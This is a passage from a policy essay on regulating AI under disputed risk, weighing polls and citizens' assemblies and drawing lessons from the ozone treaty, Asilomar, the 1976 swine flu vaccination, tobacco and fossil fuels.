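Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that their representative in the British Parliament owed them his judgment as well as his effort, and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. On that view, a senator should treat polls as evidence about what people value and then decide what to do. This seems right for most questions about AI, because few people have considered the options. Burke's view still requires a senator to address a fear that most constituents share, but allows a response they didn't suggest.

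Citizens' assemblies offer some evidence of what people think after they have considered an issue carefully. Ireland's assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners over five weekends in 2016 and 2017, and 64% then voted to make abortion legal without restriction as to reason. Many politicians thought this was more than the country would accept, but in the 2018 referendum 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

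In Texas in the 1990s, electricity companies brought together random samples of their customers to discuss where the state's power should come from. The share willing to pay a little more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% before the discussions to 84% afterwards. This suggests that ordinary people can weigh a cost to themselves against a benefit to everyone, which people polled about AI safeguards are rarely asked to do.

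Governments don't always follow the advice of citizens' assemblies. In 2020, the 150 randomly chosen members of France's climate convention, who didn't have to win an election on their measures, made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but he immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit, and his government later weakened others.

These assemblies also had an easier task than one on extinction would. The Irish members disagreed mainly about values, and the Texans could rely on agreed figures for the cost of each kind of power station. An assembly on AI could not settle the dispute between Yampolskiy and LeCun, but its members could say how much economic growth they would give up to lower a 1% risk to 0.5%, and whether their answer would change if the risk were 10%.

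### From concern to a particular law

Public concern can settle more than critics allow. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters compared three broad approaches two at a time. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They also preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. These answers give a consistent ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. This is one poll by an advocacy group, but the ranking fits other polling. Quinnipiac found 86% support for safety standards, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

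A legislator who opposes all regulation therefore can't claim to speak for the public. The legislator could still be right, but would have to explain why voters are mistaken.

The same poll shows that support for a measure can be hard to interpret without knowing the alternative. A ban was supported by 63% of respondents when the only alternative was no rules, but by 21% when the alternative was standards. An advocate for either side could quote only the figure that suits them. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative included safety rules and help for workers.

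Polls also differ on how strict the rules should be. Politico found that 48% of adults would pause AI development outright. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. The median respondent, ranked by strictness, wants to slow down. But "slow down" could mean Anthropic's six-week delay or a ten-year wait, which would have very different downsides.

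Opinion is most divided on international coordination, which matters a great deal for a halt. In the Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Republicans preferred independent action.

The larger difficulty is that pollsters describe measures by their intended effects. The AI Policy Institute described its standards as preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons and preventing AI from evading human control. Almost anyone would choose such standards over a ban if they worked. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions would work, and Irving doubts that anything short of a pause would be enough. Public worry can't settle that disagreement, however widespread it is. And under the requirement of public justification, a majority's fear doesn't justify every burden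 on people who don't share it.

Public concern most strongly supports measures that impose little burden and help against several of the things people fear. Whether the public has ignored how likely the harm is matters little for whistleblower protection, incident reports and independent testing, but it matters a great deal for a permanent ban on superintelligence. The fact that 73% of adults say they are concerned is not evidence that the danger is large or that a ban would reduce it.

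## Past decisions taken before the danger was agreed

Governments and scientists have faced disputed dangers before, and we can now see how some of their decisions turned out. An early treaty helped to save the ozone layer. An early vaccination campaign harmed people for no benefit, and biologists adopted strict safeguards that they later decided they didn't need. Governments waited decades to regulate tobacco and fossil fuels.

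### The ozone treaty of 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The chemistry was plausible, but nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

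Estimates of the eventual ozone loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. A sceptic could reasonably have said in 1985 that the danger looked smaller as the science improved.

In March 1985 governments took a first step anyway by signing the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. About a month later, Kuthunur notes, British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. No model had predicted the hole, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs, winds or the Sun had caused it.

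The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries pressed for deep cuts in CFCs. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay, describes how the European Community followed its chemical industry's position. According to DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, negotiators were unsure how much harm CFCs did and how much it would cost to give them up. The chief US negotiator, Benedick (2005), told the Senate that few gamblers would have bet on a treaty.

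Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The text covers harm "likely to result" from human activities, so nobody had to prove the harm first. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments through the Antarctic ozone hole reported strong evidence that chlorine had caused it. An environmental science textbook from Macmillan dates the definitive studies to 1988.

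The treaty was a good bargain for the United States even if the science was probably wrong. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If the benefits were either that large or zero, the treaty was worth its cost as long as the chance that the science was right was above 0.6%. If the United States acted alone, the agency expected $1.4 trillion in benefits, so the chance needed to break even was 1.5%.

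The cost was low partly because CFCs had substitutes. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, which had a quarter of the world market, identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. DuPont cut back the research in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and expanded it again as the treaty approached. The prospect of regulation therefore helped produce the substitutes that kept the cost of compliance low.

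Governments also designed the treaty to be revised. They met every few years, added more chemicals and replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. NIWA (2025), a New Zealand research institute, credits the treaty's success to this gradual tightening and to a grace period for developing countries. Donors also pledged $2.1 billion between 1991 and 2005 to a fund that helped those countries, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). Governments later used the review process to correct a mistake. HFCs, which had been adopted as substitutes, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

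The treaty worked, though a single year's measurements can mislead. The 2025 ozone hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. In November, NOAA (2026) reported that unusual weather had made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA quotes an estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. The ozone layer over Antarctica should recover by about 2066, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) warns that emissions from chemical manufacturing and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade.

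### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that such bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work. They acknowledged that the danger was only potential and that there was little data on it.

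About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They sorted experiments by how hazardous each seemed, without trying to agree on the probability of an epidemic. They matched each category to safeguards, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed rooms, and agreed to postpone a few experiments.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required some experiments to use bacteria so weakened that no more than one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could test whether bacteria met that standard, even though they could not measure the chance of an epidemic.

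The scientists mostly imposed these restrictions on themselves, but other people wanted a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the more hazardous experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel heard from both sides for several months and recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra precautions.

In 1979 NIH researchers reported putting DNA from a mouse cancer virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria almost never infected the mice, although tiny amounts of the virus itself did. Evidence like this allowed the NIH to loosen its guidelines in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. In 1982 the United States approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

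James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the whole effort. If he was right that the danger was never serious, the mistake delayed some research for a few years. That was a small loss to accept as a precaution against an epidemic, though the loss would have been much greater if the rules had stayed in place for decades.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976, influenza broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. Laboratories found that some had caught a pig virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had been infected, but nobody could find the virus spreading anywhere else. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study requested by the US health secretary, reconstructs what happened next.

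A committee of outside experts met on 10 March at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of them put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these figures with one another. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memorandum calling a pandemic a "strong possibility". It gave the government two weeks to decide, because manufacturers needed to buy the eggs in which they grow vaccine.

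In 1976, health secretary David Mathews asked an official for the probability of a pandemic and was told it was unknown. Mathews reasoned that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough to act on, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the chance had seemed too small to justify the money. The same day, he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

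Many of the doctors thought it unprofessional to put numbers on their guesses and feared that the public would misunderstand them. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about p(doom). But withholding the numbers didn't prevent misunderstanding. Within five days, an outcome that most of the experts gave a one in five chance or less was being treated as certain.

President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that the government would spend $135 million on vaccine for every American. Explicit odds might not have changed that decision. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that if a pandemic had a 2% chance of occurring and a 2% chance of being as severe as 1918, the combined chance was 0.04%. But if such a pandemic would have killed a million people, a vaccine that prevented all the deaths would have saved 400 lives in expectation, at about $340,000 per life. That is $2 million in today's money,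 well below the $10 million at which US agencies now value a life. If both chances were 20%, the vaccine would have saved 40,000 lives in expectation.

Numerical probabilities would have been more useful that summer. By July nobody had found another outbreak, and most specialists thought the danger was falling. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper answered that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, so Ford went ahead. As Neustadt and Fineberg put it, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'", so Cooper's answer did not reflect the lower danger that most specialists now saw.

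Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuit over injuries. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. In December officials suspended the programme after doctors reported that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal form of paralysis.

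A 1979 study, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program*, attributed just under one case of the syndrome per 100,000 vaccinations to the vaccine. A later review, the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?*, gives a similar figure. That rate implies about 400 cases. Early data put the risk of death at one in two million, or about 20 deaths.

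A programme that was reasonable in March could have become harmful by October. If the chance of a severe pandemic had fallen tenfold, to 0.004%, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have saved at most 40 lives in expectation, while the side effect would have killed about 100 people. Officials didn't know about the side effect in October, and the calculation leaves out the vaccine's benefits in a milder pandemic. Still, Ford had no way to notice that the case for his programme was getting weaker.

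At the March meeting Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered. *Reflections*, the last chapter of the inquiry, argues that the government should have made the vaccine immediately but started injections only after a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer's staff had rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that. Leading sceptics told the inquiry that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months. People who disagree about triggers for AI also have to judge whether a warning would come early enough.

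Sencer and Millar, two of the programme's leaders, defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), arguing that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than doing too little. That argument supports making the vaccine more than it supports injecting 40 million people after months without another outbreak.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Tobacco is a clear example of the harm that waiting can do. In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States reported that lung cancer was far more common among smokers. In 1954 American tobacco companies ran advertisements in hundreds of newspapers, in which they claimed there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the average male smoker had about ten times a non-smoker's risk.

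In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, a cancer doctor still told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about what they knew. The Surgeon General estimated that smoking killed about 20 million Americans in the 50 years after the 1964 report.

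Climate scientists had a useful but imprecise estimate by 1979, when a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The UN's climate panel didn't narrow that range for good until 2021, so a government that insisted on a more precise number would have waited 42 years. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had predicted the warming about as accurately as independent researchers did, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

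Casper and colleagues present the 1965 testimony alongside the 2024 letter from members of Congress against California's AI bill and a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They invite readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but that doesn't show that the 2024 letter was wrong. By 1965 doctors had years of data on smokers' deaths, while in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI could cause mass casualties.

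Tobacco and fossil fuels are also famous because the warnings about them were right. In 1977 US regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer. Saccharin's makers demanded more proof, and Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. The makers turned out to be right, as later research found that the cancer came from a process specific to rats. The label disappeared in 2000.

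Alexander's question about the vaccine is a better way to judge a demand for proof than looking at who makes it. Someone who honestly wants more evidence can say what evidence would be enough and help others obtain it. The tobacco companies funded research for decades without naming a result that would persuade them. An AI company that asks legislators to wait for evidence, but won't let outsiders examine its models, invites the same suspicion that it doesn't want the evidence found.

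### Why some decisions turned out better

| Case | What people could undo | Substitutes | Review | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | The limits on CFCs, and ozone loss over decades | Available within a few years | Every few years | Producers, with a fund for poorer countries |
| Asilomar safeguards | The safeguards, as evidence came in | Weakened bacteria | Repeated revision of guidelines | Mostly the researchers |
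| Swine flu vaccination | The programme, but not the injuries | Stockpiling the vaccine | No criteria set in advance | Taxpayers and injured patients |
| Delay on tobacco | The policy, but not the deaths | Few for addicted smokers | Industry resisted new rules | Smokers and their families |
| Delay on fossil fuels | The policy, but not most of the warming | Expensive for decades | Regular reports, but weak limits | People harmed by warming, including future generations |

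Unnecessary safeguards after Asilomar did little damage, while unnecessary swine flu vaccinations did more, partly because the NIH could cancel a rule but doctors couldn't take back an injection. The swine flu programme could have produced the vaccine and kept it refrigerated without vaccinating anyone. An AI law could similarly treat building the ability to halt development and using it as separate decisions.

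The effect of substitutes is easiest to see with fossil fuels, because the price of the substitutes changed while the danger and many of the companies stayed the same. Solar power became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, and countries that had resisted climate treaties built a lot of it. Regulation can also lead to cheap substitutes, as it did for CFCs, so a lack of substitutes when a law is proposed isn't always a good reason to reject it.

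Review works best when officials decide beforehand what they are looking for. The swine flu programme was reviewed again in July, but Ford had no stated assumptions to check. In February 1977, Mathews's successor, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release some of the vaccine against a different strain. He asked experts at a public meeting, then released it only for people at high risk. His decision was much smaller than Ford's and easier to explain to the public.

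People who stand to lose from a decision can be more careful about it, as may have happened at Asilomar, but they also have a reason to resist it. The ozone fund dealt with this resistance by paying countries to change. Tobacco companies had the most to lose from regulation, and they kept their profits while other people died. Owners of AI companies have both incentives, because they would lose money in a halt and would also die in an extinction.

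Five cases can't show how much each of these factors mattered. The ozone treaty had nearly every advantage, so it might have succeeded without scheduled reviews or without the fund.

### Where the comparisons with AI break down

CFCs were a minor ingredient in products that people could make another way, and DuPont could expect to sell the replacement. No one has a substitute for everything that people hope more powerful AI will do. CFCs were also easy to monitor by sampling the air, a method that can't detect a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was producing a banned CFC, and they traced much of it to eastern China.

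The biologists at Asilomar belonged to a small community that relied largely on public grants, which the NIH could withdraw. The first big genetic engineering company, Genentech, was founded the following year. AI companies, by contrast, have private money and powerful competitors, and Anthropic has already dropped a promise to pause because its rivals might not pause. The organisers of Asilomar also kept biological weapons off the agenda, whereas misuse is a large part of the dispute over AI.

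A country could vaccinate its own people against swine flu whatever its neighbours did, but a halt to AI in one country might leave the danger in place. The country would also know by the end of that winter whether the pandemic had come, whereas a government might halt AI for ten years and still not know whether it had needed to.

Tobacco killed people one at a time, so the evidence became overwhelming while most people were still alive to act on it. That can't happen if the first clear proof of a danger is extinction. Fossil fuels are the only product in these cases with an economic value comparable to what people expect from AI. They are a discouraging precedent, because global emissions kept rising for decades after countries signed their first climate treaty in 1992. But no government believed that being the first to burn the most coal would give it a permanent advantage over all the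 others, as some now believe about superintelligence.

The harm a precaution causes is also easier to count than the harm it prevents. People remember the swine flu programme as a fiasco partly because they could count the patients it harmed, while a successful precaution can look like a waste of money after a quiet decade. Ozone is an exception, because scientists understand the chemistry well enough to calculate what would have happened without the treaty. Historians also pay little attention to false alarms that everyone ignored. Famous cases like these therefore can't be used to calculate how often early action is right.

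If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, supporters will say the restrictions worked and critics will say they were never needed. The mouse experiments of 1979 suggest a way to learn more. Researchers tested the danger under containment, and the result gave regulators a reason to relax the rules. Similar tests could show whether an AI safeguard prevents anything that would otherwise happen, at least in existing systems.
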